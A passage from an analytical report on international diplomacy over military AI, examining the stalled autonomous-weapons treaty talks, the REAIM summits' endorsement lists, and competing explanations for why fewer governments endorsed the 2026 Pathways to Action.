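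At their review conference in Geneva, the parties failed on 21 November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference required consensus, so one country's objection was enough to block the mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. The United States said it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough.

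The parties settled on a compromise. In 2027 and 2028 the experts will "elaborate" an international instrument, and governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Opponents of a treaty could accept this mandate because they can help write the rules for two years and still insist at the end that the rules be voluntary.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", and an agreed task of drafting an instrument is new after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the compromise diluted. Their impatience is understandable, because armies already use such weapons and will keep developing them while the experts draft. The campaign counted 98 states that supported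 or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, including the seven that led the push: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

Those states could try the General Assembly instead, where they would not need consensus. Just Security predicted before the A Coruña summit that calls to do so would be loud if the experts' next mandate fell short of full negotiations, as it now has. States negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons this way in 2017, at a conference convened by the Assembly. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could bind its members without including the main developers of the weapons, an outcome Dutch ministers warned about in 2023.

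The choice also affects REAIM. Just Security doubted that states would agree to run two formal processes in the Assembly, one on autonomous weapons and another on military AI in general. States might merge the two, or set aside the wider subject and focus on weapons. The November compromise makes an early move to the Assembly less likely, because governments that want to avoid a decision can now say that the experts need until 2028. That may leave some room for REAIM, although many of the same diplomats would have to cover both it and the expert talks.

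### How the Assembly differs from a REAIM summit

Every UN member can vote in the Assembly without an invitation. Russia could vote against the resolutions and Iran could abstain, although neither had been welcome at the first REAIM summit. A recorded vote also makes it somewhat easier to tell why a country is missing from a REAIM list, though absences are still hard to interpret.

The majorities are less impressive than they look beside the 61 endorsements for the Blueprint or the 45 for the Pathways, because governments were agreeing to different things. The 167 states that voted for Resolution 80/58 agreed that diplomats should meet for three days, while those that endorsed the Pathways supported recommendations on testing, audit trails, legal reviews and a responsible officer in each country. These recommendations might eventually help an officer who has two minutes to check a program's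 list of forty buildings, but the resolution would not change that officer's work.

Companies and researchers also have a smaller role at the UN than at REAIM summits. At a summit, an engineer who has tested a targeting program can explain to officers why it fails on old data. Under Resolution 79/239, the engineer's company could send the Secretary-General a written submission for an annex, but the Assembly intended the Geneva exchanges "for States". This difference affects technical learning more than the drafting of texts, which governments also controlled at the summits.

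The Assembly offers more continuity than REAIM. A sponsor can bring a resolution back each autumn, and the UN has permanent staff to organise meetings and write reports, whereas a REAIM summit takes place only if a country volunteers to host it. But *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes delegations in 2025 weighing the cost of their resolutions because the UN was short of cash. In Resolution 79/239, the Assembly had already relied on voluntary contributions to fund efforts to raise awareness of military AI.

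RSIS regards the two tracks as complementary and rejects the suggestion that the UN drew states away from the A Coruña summit. It points out that the governments behind REAIM sponsored the UN resolutions themselves. In principle, the division of work is sensible, since governments could use the summits to develop detailed practices with engineers and officers, then take the most widely supported parts to the UN. So far they have taken only the general language on risks and law. The practical recommendations of the Pathways came too late for the first two resolutions, so 2026 was the first year the sponsors could have tried to bring any of them to the General Assembly.

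### Whether there will be a fourth summit

The A Coruña summit ended without any indication of a fourth. Three weeks later, on 26 February 2026, RSIS wrote that it was unclear who would host another summit or whether governments agreed that they needed one. The organisers had also gone at least four months after Seoul without naming a host, so a few weeks of silence in 2026 did not prove that the series had ended.

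The organisers evidently wanted REAIM to continue, and according to Just Security, the sponsors intended the summits to run alongside the UN track. Governments other than the three main organisers were also involved. France, Kenya and Pakistan were partners in the 2025 regional consultations, as Afina records. But partnering in a workshop costs far less than hosting a summit for a thousand people, and none of this amounts to an offer to host.

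The organisers have said little about what a fourth summit would be for, beyond closer links with industry and continued dialogue with the UN. Outside analysts have been more specific. RSIS argues that after three outcome documents, the next summit may need to drop that format and work on concrete ways to implement limits on military AI. Just Security suggests either a yearly meeting to compare experience or, more ambitiously, a permanent dialogue between summits. It also suggests that REAIM could take up the practical work that stopped when the United States abandoned the Political Declaration's working groups.

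A summit without a new declaration would let officials spend the preparatory months comparing test methods or legal reviews instead of negotiating wording, and nobody would judge the meeting by the number of endorsements. Governments that had declined to endorse a text could take part without embarrassment. But ministers are more likely to travel to a meeting that ends with something to announce, and a host government has to justify the expense at home. The choice of host may matter as much as the agenda, since RSIS expects that choice to show how much political will the middle powers have to continue without the United States and China.

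## Who endorsed which document: the three lists compared

The Call to Action has 57 endorsements, the Blueprint for Action had 61, and the Pathways to Action had 45 by July 2026. Support rose slightly after The Hague and then fell by about a quarter. Only 35 governments had endorsed the Pathways by the closing day in A Coruña. Of the 57 governments that endorsed the Call, 24 are missing from the 2026 list, while 12 governments on that list did not endorse the Call.

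### The Hague: 57 names, although the minister said more than 60

Hoekstra announced more than 60 endorsements, and Courthouse News reported 60, but the official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), has 57 names. The list is on a web page dated 16 February 2023, the day of his speech. Hoekstra may have rounded up, or included governments that had promised support and never confirmed it. In an April memo, his own officials at the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken instead wrote of support from "more than 50" countries, which would be an odd way to describe a total above 60. Just Security also gave 57 a month after the summit.

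One of the 57 is Palestine, which the Netherlands did not recognise as a state. This is presumably why the page's title mentions territories. The other 56 are UN member states, as are all 45 on the 2026 list.

Attendance is harder to establish. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reported 2,500 attendees from 100 countries and 80 government representatives. The same figures appear in a post by the organisers, quoted in Gizmodo's *Over 2,500 people attended REAIM*. The 100 may include countries whose only attendees were academics or salespeople, so the 80 states that Just Security counted at the ministers' meeting are a better base for an endorsement rate. On that base, the rate is 57 out of 80, or 71%. With 100 countries as the base, it would be 57%.

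DutchNews.nl's figure of "some 50 countries" attending is too low, because more than 50 governments endorsed the text. The reporter may have confused attendance with endorsement.

### Seoul: a total without a list

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 61 states supported the Blueprint. Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) gives the same number and puts attendance at 96 countries. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint said all 96 had sent government representatives. On that basis, the endorsement rate was 64%.

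Accounts differ on how many governments declined. Subtracting the 61 that endorsed from 96 leaves 35, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* gives 30. Both figures could be right if the foundation counted only the governments at the ministers' roundtable. The South Korean ministry reported "over 90 states" there, which is consistent with a total of 91 (61 plus 30). With 91 as the base, the endorsement rate would be 67%.

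Either way, the endorsement rate was lower in Seoul than in The Hague, although the total was higher. Sixteen more governments attended than in 2023, but only four more endorsed. The difference in rates is only four to seven percentage points, and both figures are rough, so it may not mean much. Some of it may also reflect successful outreach, since a summit that attracts new governments will attract some that are less convinced.

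The South Korean ministry's announcement names none of the 61 endorsers, and a full list is not readily available. Press reports and commentaries identify 13 of them. Daum News named three in Asia (Japan, Pakistan and South Korea), five in Europe (France, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom) and the United States. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada added Canada, and RSIS added Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines. Kenya and the Netherlands can safely be included because they co-hosted the summit. The other 46 remain unidentified, so complete lists of names can be compared only for 2023 and 2026.

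### A Coruña: from 35 to 45

On 5 February 2026, the closing day, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Just Security counted 39 later that month, and RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. By 5 July, the list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had 45 names. The ministry does not date the endorsements, so the list does not show which ten governments joined after 5 February. The list is still open, so more may have joined since July.

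| Summit | Date of count | Endorsements | Governments attending | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 16 February 2023 | 57 | 80 | 71% |
| Seoul | 10 September 2024 | 61 | 96 | 64% |
| A Coruña | 5 February 2026 | 35 | 85 | 41% |
| A Coruña | 26 February 2026 | 40 | 85 | 47% |
| A Coruña | 5 July 2026 | 45 | 85 | 53% |

Compared with Seoul's 61 endorsements, support fell by 43% on A Coruña's closing-day figure and by 26% on the July figure. The July figure is the better measure of how many governments support the Pathways, and by that measure the early reports considerably overstated the fall.

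The closing-day totals are still worth comparing, because the figures for the first two summits also date from the summits themselves and neither seems to have grown afterwards. In 2026, RSIS was still writing of "more than 50" and "more than 60" endorsements. On the last day of each summit, the count was 57 in The Hague, 61 in Seoul and 35 in A Coruña. The organisers in The Hague and Seoul had most of their support ready to announce when the ministers met, while those in A Coruña had to wait five months for more than a fifth of theirs.

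Lower attendance also accounts for part of the fall. If the 85 governments in A Coruña had endorsed at the Seoul rate of 64%, there would have been 54 endorsements. Of the drop of 16 between Seoul and July 2026, about seven are therefore due to the smaller meeting and about nine to a lower rate of endorsement among those who came. These two causes can't be fully separated, because a government that has lost interest in REAIM may not attend.

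### Why the rates are approximate

The three bases were counted differently. The 80 for The Hague are states at a ministers' meeting, the 96 for Seoul are countries that sent government representatives, and the 85 for A Coruña are delegations. The Spanish defence ministry's magazine gave the A Coruña number only as "about 85".

A government can also endorse a summit's document without attending, so some endorsers may not be among the participants. This matters most for the 53% figure. If, say, five of the ten late endorsers had not been in A Coruña, only 40 of the 85 participants, or 47%, would have endorsed the Pathways. It is therefore safer to say that roughly half of the participants eventually endorsed the document than that a majority did.

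Finally, a host can get a higher endorsement rate by inviting fewer governments. A summit with 40 like-minded governments could reach 100% and still have fewer endorsements than A Coruña, so the rates are misleading unless read alongside the totals.

### Two errors in a widely read report

The opening sentence of the Reuters report in Dawn puts the share of attending countries that agreed to the declaration at "around a third", but the report's own figures, 35 out of 85, come to 41%. The opening therefore understates support at the summit. By July the share had passed half.

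The report also states that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. This confuses the Seoul Blueprint, which China did not endorse, with the Call to Action, whose Dutch list of endorsers includes China. In an earlier Reuters report, from September 2024, Lee correctly wrote that around 60 nations "including China" had endorsed the Call.

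The second mistake, that China never endorsed a REAIM document, matters more because it makes the United States the only loss. REAIM lost China after the Call and the United States after the Blueprint. Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Call, three endorsed the Blueprint, and two, France and the United Kingdom, have endorsed the Pathways.

### Names gained and lost, by region

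The table compares the Dutch list of 2023 with the Spanish list of July 2026. "Europe outside the EU" includes Türkiye and the South Caucasus.

| Region | 2023 | On both lists | Only in 2023 | Only in 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 24 | 19 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia | Austria, Hungary, Ireland | 22 |
| Europe outside the EU | 11 | 6 | Azerbaijan, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia | Albania, Iceland, Ukraine | 9 |
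| North America | 2 | 1 | United States | None | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 2 | El Salvador | Panama | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 7 | 4 | China, Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines | 6 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 8 | 1 | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen | None | 1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 0 | Rwanda, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 33 | 24 | 12 | 45 |

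The 24 governments in the "only in 2023" column had not endorsed the Pathways by July 2026. Being in that column does not mean that a government withdrew an endorsement, because each document has its own list. The United States and China, for example, are still on record as endorsing the Call.

The largest regional drop was among the Arab states. Eight endorsed the Call, but only Morocco has endorsed the Pathways, so the group accounts for seven of the 24 missing names. Press coverage of A Coruña concentrated on the United States and China and hardly mentioned this drop.

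The group of endorsers has also become more European. European governments made up 35 of the 57 endorsers in 2023 (61%) and 31 of the 45 in 2026 (69%), mainly because they were much more likely to endorse again. Of the 35 European endorsers of the Call, 25 have endorsed the Pathways, compared with 8 of the 22 from the rest of the world: Australia, Canada, Chile, Ecuador, Japan, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea. Six newcomers from outside Europe partly offset the loss of those that did not endorse again. Sub-Saharan Africa has slightly more endorsers than in 2023, all of them different countries.

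Endorsement shifted in both directions within the EU and NATO. The three EU members that had not endorsed the Call (Austria, Hungary and Ireland) have all endorsed the Pathways, while five others endorsed only the Call. Of NATO's 30 members in February 2023, all but Albania, Hungary and Iceland endorsed the Call. Those three have now endorsed the Pathways, but eight other allies have not: the United States, Poland, the three Baltic states, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. The Pathways therefore has the endorsement of 24 of NATO's present 32 members.

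The newcomers include Austria, Ireland and Panama, three of the seven states leading the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Belgium, another of the seven, has endorsed both texts. The other three, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, are on neither list. Supporters of a treaty have therefore made different decisions about REAIM, and the suspicion in 2023 that they would stay away from it was only partly right.

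The countries that hosted regional consultations have been the most dependable endorsers. Eight countries hosted in-person meetings in 2024 and 2025, and all but the United States have endorsed the Pathways. Most of these seven had already endorsed the Call, so hosting may be a sign of support more than a cause of it. Kenya and Pakistan, however, had not endorsed the Call.

India, Israel, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Nigeria appear on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list. Their absence makes REAIM less representative, but it cannot explain the fall in endorsements, since none of them were among the original 57.

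Few of the 24 governments that endorsed the Call but not the Pathways can have objected to discussing military AI with other governments. Only the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI in December 2025, and none abstained. Palestine has no vote there, and the other 22 either voted in favour or missed the vote. The resolution did, however, ask much less of them than the Pathways did.

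### When the missing governments stopped endorsing

Without the full Seoul list, only three of the 24 changes can be dated. China endorsed the Call but declined the Blueprint, so it had stopped endorsing by September 2024. The United States endorsed both but did not endorse the A Coruña document. RSIS listed three Southeast Asian endorsers of the Blueprint, and Malaysia was not among them, so it had also stopped by the Seoul summit.

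Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but is on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list, so a comparison of only those two lists misses it. Counting Brunei, at least 70 governments have endorsed at least one REAIM document, far more than have endorsed any single one.

Of the 12 newcomers in 2026, Pakistan, Ukraine and the Philippines had already endorsed the Blueprint, and Kenya, as a co-host, must have done so too. The available names do not show whether the other eight, including Austria and Ireland, joined in Seoul or in A Coruña.

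The other 21 missing governments, among them Poland, the Baltic states and the seven Arab endorsers, could have stopped endorsing in either Seoul or A Coruña. Since 61 governments endorsed the Blueprint and 45 have endorsed the Pathways, at least 16 endorsers of the Blueprint must be missing from the 2026 list. The United States and Brunei are two of them. The other 14 or more must either be among the 21 or, like Brunei, have endorsed only the Blueprint. If none of the 21 endorsed in Seoul, then at least 14 governments besides Brunei endorsed only the Blueprint. That is possible but unlikely, so some of the 21, and perhaps most, probably endorsed in Seoul and stopped in A Coruña.

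## Why fewer states endorsed in 2026

Neither the United States nor China has publicly explained why it did not endorse the Pathways to Action. Soon after the summit, Just Security reported finding no official statement from any government about its decision. The remaining evidence consists of accounts from people who were in A Coruña, analysts' views, and the lists of endorsers. If an explanation implies that certain governments would have stopped endorsing, the lists can at least show whether they did.

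### What China and the United States said

China's delegation in A Coruña, led by Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, set out its views on military AI at length. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the ministry's account, in which Li asked all countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", comply with humanitarian law and always keep weapon systems under human control. Li also wanted the United Nations to play its part, and said that China would not enter an AI arms race. The summary contains no comment on the Pathways.

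Little of this conflicts with the document. Li even went further on weapons, asking that they stay under human control at all times, which the document does not mention. China's position was not new. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), sent to the UN ten months earlier, had already asked major powers not to seek absolute advantage through AI and recommended assessing risks early and training staff.

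Geopolitechs also summarises the reasons that Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave for China's decision. These are a journalist's views, not an official position. Jin argued that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had developed the technology first, and that China needed freedom to catch up.

The complaint about vagueness is weak, because the Call to Action was vaguer and China endorsed it. On the second point, the endorsing governments did recommend technology cooperation with developing countries, "recognizing existing asymmetries", but promised nothing specific. A more plausible explanation is that China wants to keep its military freedom. When 45 countries joined the US-led Political Declaration in November 2023, Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* quoted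 analysts who said China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

China's absence in 2026 also casts doubt on the usual explanation for its refusal in Seoul. Just Security had attributed that refusal mainly to the Blueprint's sentence on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The Pathways omitted that sentence and two other passages in the Blueprint (The Readable, *Full statement*, 2024) that might have bothered Beijing, on "irresponsible actors" and the Political Declaration. The nuclear sentence may have been reason enough for China to refuse in 2024, but removing it did not lead China to endorse again in 2026.

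The United States said even less. The Reuters report from the summit, which ThePrint carried, quotes no American official. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, where the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Radha Plumb, spoke on a plenary panel.

Jin also attributed the American decision to Washington's wish to avoid binding rules and its preference for writing its own within a small circle of allies. But the Pathways is not binding, and its endorsers include many American allies, among them 24 NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

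### American policy after January 2025

Under President Biden, the United States had promoted voluntary texts on military AI. According to Wang, the State Department welcomed the November 2023 endorsements of the Political Declaration as an important step. Ten months later, the United States endorsed the Blueprint.

US policy changed within days of President Trump's return to office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which was also non-binding but dealt mainly with civilian AI. The Political Declaration's working groups stopped meeting that year. In December, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI much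 like one it had supported a year earlier.

A month before A Coruña, the Pentagon released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, it aimed to make the military more "lethal and efficient" by adopting AI quickly, with faster procurement and less regulation. The Pathways call for armies to write test requirements into procurement and to certify systems where appropriate. An army could buy quickly and still test and certify, but officials told to buy faster are unlikely to welcome an international text that gives them more to check.

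The administration continued this approach after the summit. The Pentagon reportedly demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In March, Tencent News carried a response from the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, who warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. In April, Flatoff reported, the United States refused to let the UN Disarmament Commission put emerging technologies on its agenda.

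The American decision is unsurprising given this record, but the record does not explain it. At the UN, American diplomats objected to "centralized governance", which REAIM, a series of summits with no secretariat or inspectors, could hardly provide. They have also said that they prefer voluntary norms to a treaty on autonomous weapons, yet the Pathways is voluntary. The administration may not have wanted to endorse any language on limits that it had not written. It may also have cared too little about REAIM to argue over the wording, which would be consistent with its small delegation.

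### Whether allies held back because of Washington

The most common explanation for the wider fall is that American allies became cautious. Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a government that doesn't know where it will stand with Washington in a year finds it hard to sign principles Washington might oppose. RSIS mentions the fear in the weeks before the summit that the United States would annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. In *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026), Mark Tsagas sees "little doubt" that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant, but he doesn't name a government that hesitated for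 this reason.

Allies that depend on American protection dropped out at a lower rate than other countries, though this explanation implies a higher one. Leaving out the United States itself, 21 of the 28 current NATO members that endorsed the Call (75%) have also endorsed the Pathways, compared with 12 of the 28 other governments that endorsed the Call (43%). Japan, Germany and South Korea, which host more American troops than any other countries, all endorsed the Pathways, as did Denmark, which had the most to fear from the dispute over Greenland.

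Canada, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea, which are among the largest US allies, all endorsed the text on the closing day. Britain did so even though it had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

The explanation fits the seven allies that did not endorse better: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave and rely heavily on American support to deter an attack, so they would have reason to avoid even a small quarrel with Washington. But none of the seven voted against or abstained on the UN resolution on military AI in December, which the United States openly opposed. No one has reported American pressure on governments not to endorse the Pathways.

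Fears over Greenland peaked after that vote, so these governments may have been more nervous in February. If so, the effect should have faded as relations settled, and some of the ten governments that endorsed late may have been waiting for relations to settle. But the seven had still not endorsed in July.

The American absence may also have had a less direct effect that can't be measured from the lists. When the United States endorsed the Blueprint, a small country that declined was breaking with the leading military power in AI. In A Coruña, both leading powers declined, which would have made it easier for other governments to stay out, including those with no stake in transatlantic relations.

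### Whether the text had become too concrete

Offering a different explanation, Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Commentators in Just Security also link the lack of endorsements from key states to the shift to detailed measures, but they infer this from the document and cite no government.

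Following the detailed advice would take work. Under paragraph 13, for instance, armed forces should involve their own personnel in developing and testing AI systems, and give operators structured training before they use a system in operations. A small army that buys surveillance drones from abroad may have no access to the factory where they are tested. Its defence ministry might reasonably decline to endorse advice it could not follow. A large military power might decline because critics could measure its programmes against the advice.

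Governments with little capacity and governments with ambitious programmes to protect would therefore be likely to leave. Yemen, Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Moldova, which probably have few people who could run a testing programme for military AI, did not endorse in 2026, and neither did the United States or China, which have the most to protect. Governments that had found the earlier texts too thin would also be more willing to endorse than before, and Austria, Ireland and Panama, which all want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, did endorse the Pathways.

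Greater detail does not easily explain every country's decision. Ghana, Kenya and Senegal have endorsed, although they are unlikely to have more testing capacity than some of the earlier endorsers that did not. Estonia, whose government is known for its digital services, has not endorsed. The United States already had procedures for testing and legal review, and had put several similar measures into its own Political Declaration, so the detail would have been much less of a problem for it before 2025. China had already turned down the less detailed Blueprint, so greater detail cannot be why it first stopped endorsing. Austria, Ireland and Panama may have endorsed for other reasons as well, and may already have joined in Seoul.

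The text also qualifies its detailed provisions with phrases such as "where feasible", so a cautious ministry could endorse it and do little to carry it out. The detail therefore probably led states to delay more often than to refuse. The officials responsible for procurement, training and legal review must each clear a document that covers their work, and any of them can ask for more time.

### The prisoner's dilemma

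At the summit, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible restrictions, he told Reuters, but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. Tsagas and Jin both use this idea to explain why fewer than half of the participants signed. Jin adds that nobody can easily verify what an army does with its software, so a rival could break the rules undetected.

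The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to restrain their use of AI in targeting. Restraint means testing a program fully and giving the officer who uses it enough time to check a list of forty buildings. Without restraint, an army strikes sooner but makes more mistakes. Each cell in the table shows the value of the outcome to A, followed by its value to B. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

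| | B restrains itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by exploiting its advantage in speed. If B does not, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by keeping up. A is better off without restraint in both cases, and so is B, since the table is symmetrical. Both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

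The dilemma describes some arms races fairly well, but it does not explain well why a state would refuse to endorse the Pathways, because a government can endorse the text and change nothing. Suppose that endorsing brings a small diplomatic benefit, *b*, and a small political drawback, *c*, such as awkward questions in parliament. A state that endorses gains *b* − *c* in every cell of the table, whatever it does with its army and whatever its rival does, so it should endorse whenever *b* is larger than *c*. The dilemma by itself would therefore lead us to expect many endorsements and little restraint.

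Europe's democracies have been among the most willing to endorse, even though endorsement could constrain their armies more than those of rivals with no parliament to answer to. Once a minister has endorsed audit trails, for example, members of parliament can ask to see them. That would make *c* larger for democracies with unconstrained rivals, and under the argument those governments would be the most likely to refuse.

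Much of what the Pathways recommends would help an army even if its enemy did none of it, whereas the table also rests on the assumption that restraint is a sacrifice. An army that bombs a school because of an outdated record has wasted a weapon, missed the fighters it was looking for and given its enemy a propaganda victory. Testing takes time, and speed may sometimes be worth the extra errors, but recording which version of a program was running adds very little burden in battle.

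Several states with dangerous rivals outside the agreement have endorsed, although on the simple version of the dilemma they should stay out. Ukraine endorsed while at war with Russia, which is on none of the known lists. Pakistan has endorsed without India, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. The Philippines, which has a maritime dispute with China, is on the 2026 list, although China is not. These governments evidently decided that endorsing was compatible with defending themselves, and they have not necessarily accepted any military disadvantage.

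The best evidence on the other side comes from Poland and the Baltic states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines on 27 December 2025, six weeks before the summit. Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. The dilemma fits these countries' decision to leave well, because the treaty barred them from using a weapon that Russia could use against them.

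Of those five governments, only Finland has endorsed the Pathways, while all of the other 22 EU members except Slovakia have done so. The overlap is too large to dismiss as chance. Governments that had just freed themselves from one set of limits, with some damage to their reputation, may not have wanted to endorse another a few weeks later, even a voluntary one. Poland had also abstained in December on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. But Finland has a longer border with Russia than any other EU country and still endorsed the text, so fear of Russia alone did not decide the matter. None of the other four governments seems to have given a public reason for not endorsing.

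Brekelmans said that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand". He was not arguing for staying out, and the Netherlands endorsed the Pathways on the first day.

### Whether governments had moved to the United Nations

Some observers attribute the drop in endorsements to the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, which gave governments another forum for the subject. RSIS disagrees, because REAIM's organisers sponsored those resolutions themselves. Their sponsorship is good evidence of what they intended, but a government with only a few arms control diplomats might well have decided that one forum was enough.

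If that was common, the governments that left should be the ones that most strongly favor the UN. The United States clearly does not fit, since it opposed the UN work more openly than it opposed REAIM. Austria, which leads on the UN's autonomous weapons resolution, moved the other way and endorsed the Pathways. Mexico and Brazil also strongly favor the UN, but they had not endorsed the Call, so they cannot have contributed to the fall since The Hague.

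Attending a summit takes staff and travel money, so a move to the UN might help explain why attendance fell from 96 governments in Seoul to 85 in A Coruña. Endorsing a finished text, however, takes little more than a decision in the capital, so the move is a weaker explanation for why more than half of the governments that came did not endorse on the day.

At the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva on 15 June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for a "consensus-based governance framework with universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). REAIM meets neither condition, because Russia was not invited to the first two summits and no government can block a text, whereas China could block one in a body that works by consensus.

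China already wanted a central role for the UN in 2023, when it endorsed the Call, but the General Assembly had not yet considered military AI as a whole. By 2026 the Assembly had passed two resolutions on the subject and scheduled a meeting, so China could decline to endorse the Pathways and still show that it was taking part in the debate. This is an inference, but unlike the nuclear sentence, it can account for China's absence in 2026.

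### Delay and the date of the count

RSIS also blames the momentum that governments lost when the summit slipped from 2025 into 2026. But the gap between The Hague and Seoul was two months longer, and endorsements still rose slightly. If the postponement did harm, it was probably because of three events in the ten weeks before the summit, which a September 2025 meeting would have preceded: the United States voted against the UN resolution, the Pentagon published its new strategy, and the Greenland dispute came to a head.

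The preparations also ended late, with the last regional consultation only eight weeks before the summit. Some governments had already found that they had too little time to get the Blueprint approved at home, and the Pathways, a longer and more technical document, was bound to need more. No published account gives the date when the drafters sent out its final version.

Slow approval has more direct support than any other explanation for the low count in early headlines. Governments kept endorsing after the summit, as would be expected if slow approval was the main problem. The closing-day count was 26 below Seoul's total, and ten later endorsements have closed 38% of that gap.

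But new endorsements slowed. Five governments joined in the three weeks after the summit, and five more in the following 18 weeks. At the later pace, the Pathways would need more than a year from July 2026 to reach 61 endorsements. Even a slow ministry does not usually take that long to approve a voluntary text, so slow approval cannot explain most of the remaining gap.

### How the explanations compare

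The early count is the best-supported explanation for the figure of 35, but it does not explain the lasting gap of 16. The best-supported explanation for that gap is that the 2026 text was more concrete. The document did become more concrete, Afina knew the process from the inside, and the missing states include both weak administrations and strong military powers. The support is still only moderate, because Afina spoke of "some" governments without naming them and several countries with little capacity have endorsed.

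American policy is the next best-supported explanation. It clearly accounts for the loss of the United States, and delegates in A Coruña said that it affected others. But it doesn't explain how allies behaved in general, since they were much more likely than other countries to endorse again. Fear of being constrained while a rival is not ranks fourth. It may well have mattered in Poland and the Baltic states, but it can't explain the decisions of Ukraine or Pakistan, and the formal prisoner's dilemma does not describe a choice about a voluntary text. The move to the United Nations has the least support as an explanation, though it is a possible reason for China's decision.

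These explanations can also combine. For example, an official in Tallinn might have had to clear a long document with several departments, under a government newly wary of arms restrictions, with no American endorsement to point to. Any one of these obstacles alone might not have prevented an endorsement.

None of the five explanations accounts well for the Arab states. The seven that have not endorsed again differ widely in wealth, military capacity and relations with Washington. Morocco, the only Arab government that has endorsed both the Call and the Pathways, was not a partner in either round of consultations.

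The most useful missing evidence is the full list of the 61 governments that endorsed the Blueprint. If Poland and the Baltic states are not on it, then neither the strained relations of 2026 nor the Pathways' extra detail can be what first made them stop endorsing. The same reasoning applies to the Arab states. South Korea's foreign ministry has the list, and Spain's presumably knows the date of each endorsement since February. The governments' own reasons would be harder to get, though a member of parliament in Warsaw or Tallinn could ask the defence minister.

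## What non-binding declarations have done for norms on military AI

The endorsement lists show which governments endorsed a text, but not whether their armed forces behave differently or whether a government that ignores a recommendation feels any need to explain itself. A norm can be strong without such a list, since most soldiers would hesitate to fire on an ambulance even if they couldn't name the treaty that protects it. And if a declaration's recommendations are so undemanding that almost any government could endorse them, the norm may be weak despite many endorsements.

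### How norms spread

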